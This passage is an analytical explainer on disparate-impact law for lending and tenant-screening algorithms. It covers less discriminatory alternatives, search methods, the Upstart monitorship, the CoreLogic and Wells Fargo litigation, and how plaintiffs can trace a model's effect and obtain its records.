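Once a plaintiff proves a disparity, the landlord or lender can defend its model as necessary to a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can then respond with a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), which is another rule or model that serves the same interest with a smaller disparity.

### What the defendant has to justify

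A model can predict its target variable accurately without serving the interest the defendant cites to justify using it. Landlords want to avoid unpaid rent, whereas credit scores predict missed debt payments. Some people in financial trouble pay the rent before the credit card bill, because they can be evicted for missing rent. To justify using a credit score, a landlord would need evidence from tenancies that people with lower scores leave more rent unpaid.

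Even a model trained on tenancy records can have the wrong target. Suppose two people apply for the same $2,000-a-month apartment. One has no voucher and a 5 per cent chance of missing a month's rent. The other has a voucher that covers 70 per cent of the rent, and a 10 per cent chance of missing the remaining $600. A model that predicts missed payments rates the voucher-holder as twice as risky. But the landlord's expected monthly loss is $100 on the first applicant and $60 on the second, so a model that predicted unpaid dollars would reverse the ranking. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar change in models that select tax returns for audit. Predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether the taxpayer had committed fraud, reduced the disparate impact and required no new data.

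A model can also predict well overall but poorly for one group. Lenders often measure performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Suppose a model's AUC is 0.78 for white applicants and 0.60 for Black applicants. If most applicants are white, the overall AUC will look respectable, even though the model ranks Black applicants only slightly better than chance. Lam notes that minority consumers are more likely to have little or no credit history, which gives a model less information about them. A tester should therefore calculate the AUC separately for each group.

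If the dispute is about one input, the developer can retrain the model without it. Suppose removing credit scores from a tenant-screening model lowers its AUC for unpaid rent from 0.720 to 0.719. The landlord would then struggle to argue that the scores are necessary. A fall to 0.650 would support the landlord's case, unless a better measure of the same thing is available. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, give the example of gross income, which can disadvantage elderly applicants because it ignores differences in tax. A lender can keep income in the model and adjust it for the extra value of untaxed income.

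### Ways to search for an alternative

Less discriminatory alternatives often exist because two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If each model classifies 800 of 1,000 applicants correctly, one may wrongly refuse mostly Black applicants while the other's errors are spread more evenly across racial groups.

The simplest search is the drop-one method. The developer removes one input, retrains the model, records its accuracy and disparity, then restores the input and removes the next. A model with 50 inputs needs 50 retrainings. Like other methods that test one input at a time, it can miss a proxy formed by several inputs together.

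A broader search varies the training settings, such as the random starting point, model complexity and the combination of inputs. The developer trains hundreds or thousands of candidates, discards those that predict too poorly and picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue for searching across model types as well as the settings within one type.

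Developers can also penalise disparity during training. An ordinary model learns by minimising its prediction error. The developer can make it minimise this sum instead:

prediction error + λ × disparity

When λ is zero, the result is the ordinary model, and raising λ gives more weight to reducing the disparity. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts race from the first model's scores, and training penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. The lending platform Upstart describes its use of this approach in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*.

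The last option is to adjust scores after training. Setting a lower cut-off for one race closes the gap directly but is plainly disparate treatment. Other methods choose at random between several models for each application. Gillis and colleagues object that a refused applicant could then keep reapplying until a more favourable model came up.

### How close an alternative must come

Suppose a mortgage lender's search produces two alternatives to its current model, A. The lender sets each model's cut-off so that all three approve the same number of people.

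| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio | Extra defaults per 10,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 0.780 | 0.76 | – |
| B | 0.778 | 0.82 | 2 |
| C | 0.765 | 0.88 | 20 |

The models form a frontier, along which each reduction in disparity lowers accuracy somewhat. Whether B or C counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on the standard.

| Standard for an alternative | Models that qualify |
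|---|---|
| No loss of measured performance | Neither |
| AUC at most 1 per cent lower | B |
| AUC at most 2 per cent lower | B and C |
| AUC within A's margin of error, 0.772 to 0.788 | B |
| The same, but with a smaller test sample and a margin of 0.760 to 0.800 | B and C |

The law does not settle which standard an alternative must meet. According to Gillis and colleagues, courts in housing and credit cases have rarely reached this step. In employment cases, some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative. HUD declined to require that in 2013, reasoning that many housing practices are hard to quantify. Its abandoned 2020 rule would have excluded alternatives with "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it wrote that some increase in cost would not by itself defeat an alternative. In its 2015 case against Honda's finance company, as in its case against Toyota's, the CFPB identified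 three alternatives to dealers' discretionary markups, all of which would have reduced interest revenue.

Under these authorities, B has a strong claim to be an LDA, because two extra defaults in 10,000 loans are a weak reason for calling A necessary. C is harder to judge. If each default costs $50,000, C costs the lender $1 million more per 10,000 loans, or $100 a loan, and a court could reasonably call that material. But the lender could not reject C merely because B passes the four-fifths rule, because B's larger disparity is also avoidable if C serves the lender's interest well enough.

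### What practitioners described

Lenders seldom disclose how they make these choices. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. All the interviewees who worked for institutions covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams generally rank models by risk and examine most closely those that decide approvals or prices.

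They also review each model's inputs. A former regulator said that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear connection to creditworthiness, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned. Institutions then test high-risk models for disparate impact, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio and the standardised mean difference.

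When a test revealed a disparity, most participants relied mainly on drop-one searches to reduce it. Several doubted that these searches could work on complex models, and one engineer called the method "old school". A few participants described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original.

Many firms would accept almost no loss of performance. The former regulator described several as "0 change" companies. A vendor recalled modellers who rejected alternatives with Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistics of 0.48 and 0.49 because the original model scored 0.50. The KS statistic is the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of good borrowers a model approves and the share of defaulters it approves. The vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before retraining it.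 This weakens the claim that a much smaller loss would defeat the business purpose, although the loss from an alternative would come on top of the usual decline.

Many lenders keep race data from their modellers so that nobody can use race as an input. At some, the modellers cannot see disparity test results either. One engineer said that modellers would be told to change a model but not what to change. Another institution lets modellers use an automatic disparity estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could indirectly extract the race data. A few firms have begun to let the modelling team run the tests itself after it has finished its most accurate model.

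Participants complained that regulators had set no official threshold for disparity or for acceptable loss of performance. Some firms used this freedom to try newer methods, while others did the minimum and wrote memos defending the model they already had. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data. Another lawyer's firm considered a model low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group matched past default rates. That comparison cannot detect label bias, and a model can pass it even when a less discriminatory one would predict just as well.

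Fair lending teams only advise, and executives can reject an alternative model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Participants said regulators' examinations motivated their work more than lawsuits did. Several federal regulators have since stopped examining lenders for disparate impact, so current practice may be weaker than these accounts suggest. The study also included no small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers too favourably.

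### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's dispute with its independent monitor shows how much the standard for a less discriminatory alternative matters. Upstart uses machine learning and unusual data, including education, to approve and price consumer loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding. That December the centre, Upstart and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor to test the model (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

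In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race. Its method could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs. The monitor did find significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. The parties' announcement, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), mentions no pricing disparities, but the final report lists some for Black, Hispanic and female borrowers that fell below the monitor's threshold for practical significance.

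Upstart's model predicted both default and early repayment, and combined the two to estimate the cash each loan would bring in. Early repayment costs a lender interest but is not a failure to repay. Coots and colleagues report that creditworthiness is the only justification courts have accepted. If so, a plaintiff could challenge the model's use of early repayment. The monitor did not investigate this and assumed that Upstart could justify the model.

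The monitor then searched combinations of inputs and training settings. It calculated a margin of error for the original model's performance and treated an alternative as viable if it performed within that margin. In September 2022 it identified an alternative that would probably have qualified, but Upstart had already updated its model, according to Relman Colfax's page on the case. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the method to later models.

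Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected this standard, arguing that it would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The monitor disagreed, warning that if an alternative must exactly match the original's measured performance, "less discriminatory models may rarely if ever be adopted". It conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

The monitor was right that a difference smaller than the measurement error is poor evidence that the original model is better. But a margin around one model's performance is a crude measure of that error. When two models score the same applicants, much of the chance variation affects both, so a tester can often estimate the difference in their performance more precisely than the performance of either model. A small test sample also widens the margin and lets weaker alternatives qualify. A confidence interval for the difference would account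 for the shared variation, but it wouldn't make up for a small sample. The parties would still have to decide how large a loss in performance matters to the business.

### Whether a search can find a reliable alternative

Gillis and colleagues developed a method that either finds a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists, provided the model is a weighted sum of its inputs. An alternative qualifies only if it refuses no more good borrowers and approves no more defaulters than the original. An optimisation program then finds the smallest disparity that any qualifying model can achieve.

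These limits are stricter than equal accuracy because the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose a lender loses L when a borrower defaults and earns R when a borrower repays. It profits on average from applicants whose probability of repayment is above:

L ÷ (L + R)

If a default costs the lender $10,000 and a repaid loan earns $2,000, the lender should approve only applicants with at least an 83 per cent chance of repaying. Suppose two equally accurate models each misjudge 200 applicants. The first wrongly approves 50 and wrongly refuses 150, which costs the lender $800,000. The second wrongly approves 150 and wrongly refuses 50, which costs $1.6 million.

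A proof that no alternative exists covers only the dataset and type of model searched. A different type of model, a new input or a better target variable might still reduce the disparity.

A plaintiff's alternative can also look better than it is. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) imagine a rule that approves exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and everyone who has applied since the lender launched its model. On the lender's records, the rule has perfect accuracy before launch and no disparity afterwards, yet it is useless for new applicants. They conclude that a court must judge an alternative by how it would reasonably be expected to perform in future, and that a much more complex model deserves more suspicion. They would use the data the lender had before launch to judge whether it acted wrongly.

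Lenders may argue that a disparity is unavoidable when groups repay at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. Suppose two groups have 500 applicants each, of whom 90 per cent would repay in the first and 80 per cent in the second. A perfect model would approve 450 and 400 people, a gap of 10 percentage points. If performance is the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of defaulters approved, this model scores 1. Closing the gap with the smallest loss of performance means refusing 50 of the 850 good borrowers, or 5.9 per cent, which lowers the score to 0.94. A disparity is therefore mathematically unavoidable only for models that score above 0.94. The KS statistic is this measure at the best cut-off, and the lender's model in the vendor's example scored 0.50. However, the calculation relies on knowing who will repay, so it does not show that a developer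 could use application data to find a model that performs as well without a gap.

Retraining experiments give a better idea of what a developer can find. Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random samples of American census data to predict income. From up to 100 candidates, they chose the model with the smallest gap and tested it on new data. For decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points with no significant loss of performance. For logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, but performance also fell. The gap did not fall significantly on a much smaller German credit dataset.

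In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues ran similar tests on three public datasets, including mortgage applications from New York. Disparity often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a per cent.

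They also devised a rule for when to stop. It multiplies the smallest gap found so far by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. After t models, at 95 per cent confidence, that limit is:

1 − ((t − 1) ÷ 0.05 + 1)^(−1 ÷ (t − 1))

If the smallest gap after 100 models is 10 percentage points, the limit is 7.4 per cent of that gap, so one more model should reduce it by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the most to expect from one more is about 0.1 points. A lender can stop when the expected reduction no longer justifies the cost, and show a court the calculation. The rule covers only the kind of retraining the lender chose, so a lender that retrained a model 1,000 times with the wrong target variable cannot use it as an excuse.

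Training about four million models for the study cost roughly $165 in computing. Each model used data on only 3,000 people, so a large lender would pay more per model and might find less variation.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an LDA exists, which accounts for the missing repayment records of refused applicants. The test starts from the hypothesis that no LDA exists, so one may still exist when the data are too limited to reject it.

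### Who should have to search

HUD gave plaintiffs the burden of proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black and colleagues argue that companies should have to make a reasonable search before using a model. They would make that search part of the defendant's justification, reasoning that a model is not "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

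Older employment law gives some support for making defendants look for less discriminatory alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. The 1978 employment guidelines also expected employers to look for alternatives when validating a test. Since *Albemarle*, however, most courts have required the plaintiff to prove that an alternative exists.

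Their practical argument is stronger. Developers already compare many candidates for accuracy, so comparing disparities as well adds little work, whereas a plaintiff starts without the model or the data. Even with Upstart's cooperation, the monitor needed most of two years to identify an alternative.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* instead favours leaving the burden with plaintiffs if they can obtain data for testing, because a company may not carry out a costly search honestly. The interviews lend some support to this doubt, since one engineer said that many institutions mainly wanted to put on "a credible performance" for regulators. But plaintiffs with the data can check the company's search as well as run their own, so their access to data is not a reason to excuse the company from searching.

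A duty to search would also create evidence of the models a lender considered and rejected, which Black and colleagues would let a plaintiff cite. Laufer and colleagues caution against automatically penalising the lender, because a lender searching in good faith can pass over the best candidate. In one of their tests, the model with the smallest gap on the evaluation data also had the smallest gap on new data only 37 per cent of the time. Courts could avoid this problem by judging the lender's choice on the figures it had at the time.

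### Whether using race data in the search is lawful

A search for an LDA uses race data to compare models, and critics argue that choosing a model because of its racial results is disparate treatment. They cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". On this view, because a lender may not add points to Black applicants' scores, it also may not choose a model's weights to achieve the same result. The legal scholar Jason Bent argues that race-aware corrections need the same justification as affirmative action. But Pauline Kim, who supports a duty to search, argues that some of these corrections do not discriminate.

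Black and colleagues reply that the Harvard case concerned the use of race in decisions about individuals, whereas a developer who chooses between two models applies the chosen one to everyone. They add that the Constitution's equal protection clause does not directly bind private companies. But Harvard is private too, and the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through Title VI, which also binds landlords that receive federal money.

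*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a firefighters' promotion test whose results the city of New Haven discarded because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for people of all races. If courts apply the same reasoning to lending and housing models, comparing candidate models before launch will be legally safer than withdrawing results that applicants have already received. A mortgage lender can also defend its choice of model by citing its potential disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act. That argument is weaker for a car lender now that the CFPB denies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act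 covers disparate impact.

The legal risk depends largely on the stage at which the developer uses race data.

| Method | Use of race data | Risk of a disparate treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one input at a time | Measuring the gap after each change | Low |
| Train many candidates | Choosing among finished models | Fairly low, though critics object to the motive |
| Penalise disparity in training | Setting the model's weights | Disputed; Regulation B may prohibit it for credit |
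| Set different cut-offs by race | Deciding individual applications | Very high |

Lenders' lawyers seem to draw similar distinctions. One engineer in the interview study said the firm's legal team approved using demographic data to compare models after training. Many other firms avoided any method that used such data during training, even though most participants thought newer methods were necessary for complex models. Two developers could therefore face different legal risks for the same model if one chose it from 1,000 candidates and the other produced it by penalising disparity during training.

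## Proving the claim against a lender, landlord or software vendor

Courts consider less discriminatory alternatives at the last step of a disparate impact case, and few plaintiffs suing over housing or lending software have reached it. Most of their cases have centered on the first step, where the plaintiff must show that the defendant's own practice caused a disparity.

### The CrimSAFE trial

In April 2018 Carmen Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group, sued CoreLogic over CrimSAFE, the tool that had flagged her son Mikhail's shoplifting charge. CrimSAFE searches more than half a billion criminal records and reports those the landlord has chosen to consider. The landlord chooses by filling in a grid with a row for each of 36 types of offence and four columns, which separate felonies from lesser offences and convictions from charges. In each box the landlord enters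 how many years such a record should matter, up to 99 for a conviction and 7 for a charge.

WinnResidential, which managed the Arroyos' building, set its grid to count charges like Mikhail's and hid the details from its on-site staff. It settled in 2017 for $50,000, so the lawsuit concerned only the software company.

In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, the plaintiffs could not calculate what share of each racial group CoreLogic's CrimSAFE had flagged. Landlords did not tell CoreLogic their applicants' race, and the criminal records it matched sometimes listed race but covered only people with records. The plaintiffs' first expert, Christopher Wildeman, used surveys and prison data to estimate how likely people of each race were to have been arrested, convicted or jailed. A second expert, Allan Parnell, applied the incarceration estimates to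 renters in Connecticut. In August 2020, Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut accepted general population figures as a substitute for the missing applicant data. She reasoned that a company cannot escape a claim by failing to record race.

CoreLogic's statistician objected that Wildeman gave no margins of error, and that the estimates for Hispanic people over a four-year period were too uncertain to use. Wildeman replied that the overall pattern mattered more than any single figure. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2021), from the same court, the judge admitted both experts' evidence and said that CoreLogic's objections affected only the weight of the evidence. A tester should still report margins of error, because a judge who admits an estimate can later discount it.

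The same ruling limited CoreLogic's evidence of justification. The court allowed its expert, an experienced property manager, to describe how landlords use screening reports, but barred him from testifying that CrimSAFE was objective or necessary, or that screening protects tenants, because he had no data or method to support those opinions.

In the same court's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), Judge Bryant ruled for CoreLogic after a ten-day trial without deciding whether CrimSAFE had a racial effect. She held that the landlord, not CoreLogic, had refused Mikhail, because WinnResidential had decided which records counted, who could see them, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept him.

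The plaintiffs had contrary evidence. CoreLogic had told prospective customers that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff", and some of its training material used the word "decline" for a match. WinnResidential had told a state agency that it did not know the facts behind its screening results and trusted its vendor. The judge gave more weight to the instructions in CrimSAFE's standard message, which were to verify the records and follow the housing provider's own policies, and to WinnResidential executives' ability to open the full report.

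CoreLogic also sold an unfiltered product, CrimCHECK, which flagged 14 per cent of one pool of applicants, while CrimSAFE flagged 6 per cent. The filter therefore cleared many people whom a landlord might otherwise have refused, but it did not necessarily reduce the racial disparity. If CrimCHECK flagged 20 per cent of Black applicants and 12 per cent of white applicants, and CrimSAFE flagged 10 and 5 per cent, the ratio between the groups would rise from 1.7 to 2 even though fewer people of both races were flagged. To show that CrimSAFE raised the ratio, the plaintiffs would have needed results by race from both products.

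### The Second Circuit's decision

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the fair housing judgment on 20 February 2026 in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), but partly for different reasons. It first held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue. The Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and teaching people about criminal record screening, and under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, such spending does not count as an injury. Because the Arroyos are Hispanic, the Center's lack of standing ended the claim on behalf of Black applicants.

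The Second Circuit then corrected the trial judge on a point that helps future plaintiffs. She had required the plaintiffs to show that the Fair Housing Act covered CoreLogic before she considered their evidence. The court held that the Act exempts no class of defendant, so a software vendor can be liable if it causes a refusal.

Arroyo lost on causation. The Supreme Court held in *Bank of America v. City of Miami* (2017) that the Act requires a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and that foreseeable harm is not enough. The Second Circuit read this as limiting liability to harm at the first step after the conduct. After CoreLogic supplied the software, WinnResidential chose the settings, decided who could see the records and refused Mikhail's application.

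Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor manipulates a manager into dismissing someone. The court replied that WinnResidential had applied its own policies, so it was not merely carrying out CoreLogic's.

Her disability claims concerned CoreLogic's refusal to send her Mikhail's file. Staff had asked for a power of attorney, which he lacked the capacity to sign. The court found no general policy of demanding one, and no evidence that any other court-appointed conservator had asked for a file. It also held that CoreLogic could reasonably insist on a visible seal on her conservatorship certificate. The certificate had no such seal, so the court reversed the trial judge's small award under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

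In November 2023 the federal government argued on appeal that a screening company can be liable, according to Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*. The court agreed that such a company can be liable but did not find CoreLogic liable in this case. The decision appears to stand, though it binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

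The reasoning is persuasive about the settings, because WinnResidential chose them, but less so about choices that CoreLogic made for all its customers. In her 2020 ruling, Judge Bryant noted that CrimSAFE put traffic accidents involving damage in the same category as vandalism. A landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding those drivers, and CoreLogic's expert conceded that such accidents have nothing to do with suitability as a tenant. A driver refused housing because of such an accident would have a stronger claim against the vendor than Mikhail, who was charged with shoplifting.

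### SafeRent's own formula

*A Home for Digital Equity* treats the CoreLogic case and Mary Louis's case against SafeRent as the leading examples of disparate impact suits over tenant screening. Both cases involve the same business, since CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions later became SafeRent Solutions. CrimSAFE, the product in the CoreLogic case, applies rules the landlord chooses, while the score in Louis's case came from a formula that SafeRent designed and whose weights the landlord could not see.

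That difference helps a plaintiff under the Second Circuit's reasoning. Louis alleged that the management company said it could not override the result. If so, the company based its refusal on the score, with little independent judgement.

But the Massachusetts judge who let Louis's claim proceed in July 2023 had to assume that her allegations were true. Arroyo's claim had also survived that stage. At trial, SafeRent could have produced evidence that landlords set their own cut-offs or made exceptions, so the ruling shows only that a plaintiff can sue the designer of a score.

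Under the 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for applicants with housing vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score for those applicants. This addresses the formula's failure to count the voucher, but it does less about the use of credit data as a proxy for race, because SafeRent can still score applicants without vouchers.

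### Wells Fargo and the missing cause

Eight Black and Hispanic borrowers sought to represent at least 119,100 people whom Wells Fargo had refused loans or charged more since 2018. Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let them sue as a class in *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* (2025).

The plaintiffs challenged what they called the "CORE/ECS underwriting system", which combined three things:

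- CORE, a workflow tool that guides each application through the bank and displays information to staff.
- The Risk Engine, which assigns applicants to credit risk classes. Its largest component alone contains 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes.
- The Enhanced Credit Score (ECS), a pair of scorecards, one for government loans and one for conventional loans. According to the bank, each fits on two or three sheets of paper, and a person could calculate the score by hand.

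Human underwriters saw the results and made the final decisions. The plaintiffs' expert, Amanda Kurzendoerfer, ran a regression that controlled for key underwriting factors and found that white applicants still had a significantly higher approval rate. The bank's expert, Marsha Courchane, did not substantially dispute the gap, but argued that the regression could not explain it and that someone would have to read individual files to learn why the bank had refused each applicant.

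Judge Donato agreed that the plaintiffs had not connected the gap to the system. They had shown that every application passed through it and that outcomes differed by race, but robust causality also required them to show how the system produced the difference. A regression on final decisions cannot show whether the score, the rules or the underwriters created the gap, because it measures their combined effect.

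The plaintiffs said that Wells Fargo had itself identified three inputs to the ECS as possible proxies for race: serious negative entries on a credit report, the average age of an applicant's accounts, and recent credit inquiries. They argued that the bank could not say what was causing the disparity. The judge answered that the plaintiffs, not the bank, had to prove the cause.

The plaintiffs' class definition made this harder. To show that class members were creditworthy, the plaintiffs included home buyers and refinancing applicants whom either outside underwriting software or the ECS had approved, but whom Wells Fargo then refused. If the ECS approved an applicant and an underwriter then refused them, the score probably did not cause the refusal.

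The ruling also relied on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women. Local managers had decided their pay and promotions, so no single answer explained why each woman had fared worse. An automated rule should be easier to challenge in a class action, because the same rule applies to everyone. But the plaintiffs relied heavily on an older case about brokers' discretion over loan prices. That case fit their theory poorly, and *Dukes* had undermined it.

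Judge Donato left the named plaintiffs' claims for individual trials, without deciding whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. That is a serious setback for the other applicants, since few people can afford an expert analysis of a bank's software to contest one refused loan.

### Surviving the first ruling

Two other cases show that a plaintiff may need little evidence to begin. CNN reported in December 2023 that Navy Federal Credit Union had approved more than 75 per cent of white applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in 2022, but fewer than half of Black applicants. Several applicants sued, blaming a partly automated underwriting process that they could not inspect. In May 2024 a federal judge in Virginia let their disparate impact claims proceed but struck out the class allegations. The applicants appealed that part of the ruling to the Fourth Circuit.

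In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois alleged that the insurer's fraud-detection software subjected their claims to extra scrutiny. They relied on a survey of about 800 customers, in which Black homeowners reported more delays and paperwork than white homeowners. In September 2023 a federal judge let part of their Fair Housing Act case proceed.

Neither kind of evidence would be enough at trial. Public mortgage data omit applicants' credit scores, and a survey cannot show whether software or an employee asked for the extra documents. The State Farm plaintiffs would need the fraud score for each claim and a record of what staff did after seeing it. The early evidence is useful mainly because it gets plaintiffs to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records.

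### Naming the policy and tracing its effect

A narrow claim is easier to prove than a challenge to an entire lending system, in which the plaintiff must contest every rule. In 2025 the Second Circuit upheld a verdict against Emigrant, a New York lender that raised the interest rate on its refinancing loans to 18 per cent after a missed payment. Jurors could connect the harm to the terms of one product and the way Emigrant marketed it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026).

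The Second Circuit has not required judges to use the words "robust causality" when instructing a jury, but it noted that other appeals courts give the phrase more weight. A plaintiff can prepare for either approach by measuring the software's effect separately from that of the people who use it. For example, a lender's score might sort applicants into two risk classes before underwriters decide.

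| Risk class | White applicants | White approvals | Black applicants | Black approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 800 | 720 (90%) | 600 | 510 (85%) |
| Worse | 200 | 80 (40%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1,000 | 630 (63%) |

The gap is 17 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. Apply the white approval rates to the Black applicants in each class. The lender would then have approved 540 + 160 = 700 of them, or 70 per cent. Differences between groups within the same class therefore account for 7 points, and the sorting into classes accounts for the other 10.
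2. Recalculate every score without the suspected proxies. Suppose this moves 80 Black applicants into the better class and no white applicants change class.
3. Apply the white approval rates again. The lender would approve 612 + 128 = 740 Black applicants, or 74 per cent, so the suspected proxies account for 4 of the 10 points.

The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the expert starts with the Black approval rates, the sorting accounts for 11 points and differences within classes account for 6. The expert should report both versions.

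The third step assumes that underwriters would follow the new classes as they followed the old ones. An expert can test whether the class influences them by comparing applicants just above and just below the boundary. If approvals jump from 50 to 80 per cent between people with almost identical scores, and nothing else changes at that point, the class caused the jump. The lender could not then argue that its underwriters would have reached the same decisions anyway. The same result would help with a class action, because it gives applicants near the boundary a common answer to why the lender refused them. It is weaker evidence about applicants far below the boundary, whom underwriters might have refused under any system.

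This analysis would have been practical for at least part of the Wells Fargo system. An expert with the applicants' credit data could have recalculated the two scorecards without the three suspected inputs, then checked whose risk class changed. Rerunning 14,000 rules would have required the bank's software, but not an explanation of every rule.

### Getting the model and its records

A copy of the model is of little use without the records that show how people used it.

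| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The version of the model in use on each date | What it would have produced with different inputs |
| Each applicant's inputs, score and final outcome | Where in the process the gap arises |
| Settings, with the date and author of each change | Whether the vendor or its customer chose a rule |
| Logs of opened reports and overridden results | Whether staff reviewed the result or simply followed it |
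| Internal disparity tests and the replies to them | What the company knew and which alternatives it considered |

Plaintiffs should ask a company to preserve these records as soon as a dispute begins, since it may replace a model before discovery. If the company claims that its model is a trade secret, a court can allow only the parties' lawyers and experts to see it. Plaintiffs may also need a court order for records that only another company holds. In Arroyo's case, CoreLogic argued that the plaintiffs should have got data on applicants' race from WinnResidential. Judge Bryant excused them in 2020, partly because their claims covered other buildings and CoreLogic had not produced a list of the Connecticut properties that used CrimSAFE.

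### Dividing responsibility between vendor and user

A landlord and its software vendor can each try to shift responsibility to the other, as happened in the CoreLogic case. WinnResidential told the state agency that it relied on CoreLogic's results, and CoreLogic told the court that the landlord made the decision. Their contract made WinnResidential solely responsible for legal compliance. Such a clause can determine which company pays, but it does not prevent an applicant from suing either one.

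A plaintiff can reduce this problem by suing both the landlord and the vendor and asking who controlled each part of the decision. If the landlord chose to count old charges, the claim over that rule is mainly against the landlord. If the vendor chose the inputs and weights of a score, the vendor is the better target. Both may be responsible when a landlord sets a high cut-off on a biased score. An expert can separate their contributions by rerunning the decisions for the same applicants with a different cut-off, then with a different score that approves the same number of people.

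Logs are the best evidence on whether the landlord exercised independent judgement. If a vendor's score recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and the landlord refuses 990 of them without opening their files, that would support the argument that the landlord simply applied the vendor's formula. The same figures would be weaker evidence against the vendor of a product like CrimSAFE, because staff who follow its results automatically are still applying their own company's settings.

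### What an examiner can see

A bank examiner can see a model without first surviving a motion to dismiss or winning class certification. The examiner can ask for the inputs and validation reports, have the bank rerun the model on past applications, and question the staff who built it. An examiner who learned that a bank suspected three of its own inputs could ask the bank to test them. In the Wells Fargo case, the plaintiffs still had to prove the cause themselves despite the bank's suspicion.

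Examination findings are usually confidential, so other applicants may never learn of a problem, and a bank can correct its model without compensating the people it refused. Several federal regulators have also stopped looking for disparate impact, which removes the main reason to rerun a race-blind model. State authorities can partly make up for this, as Massachusetts did by requiring annual tests in its settlement with Earnest.

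No one routinely checks the models used by landlords and tenant-screening companies for racial disparities, as bank examiners do for banks. HUD and state civil rights agencies can investigate complaints, but an applicant has to suspect discrimination before complaining. Arroyo learned which record had led to her son's refusal only about eight months later.
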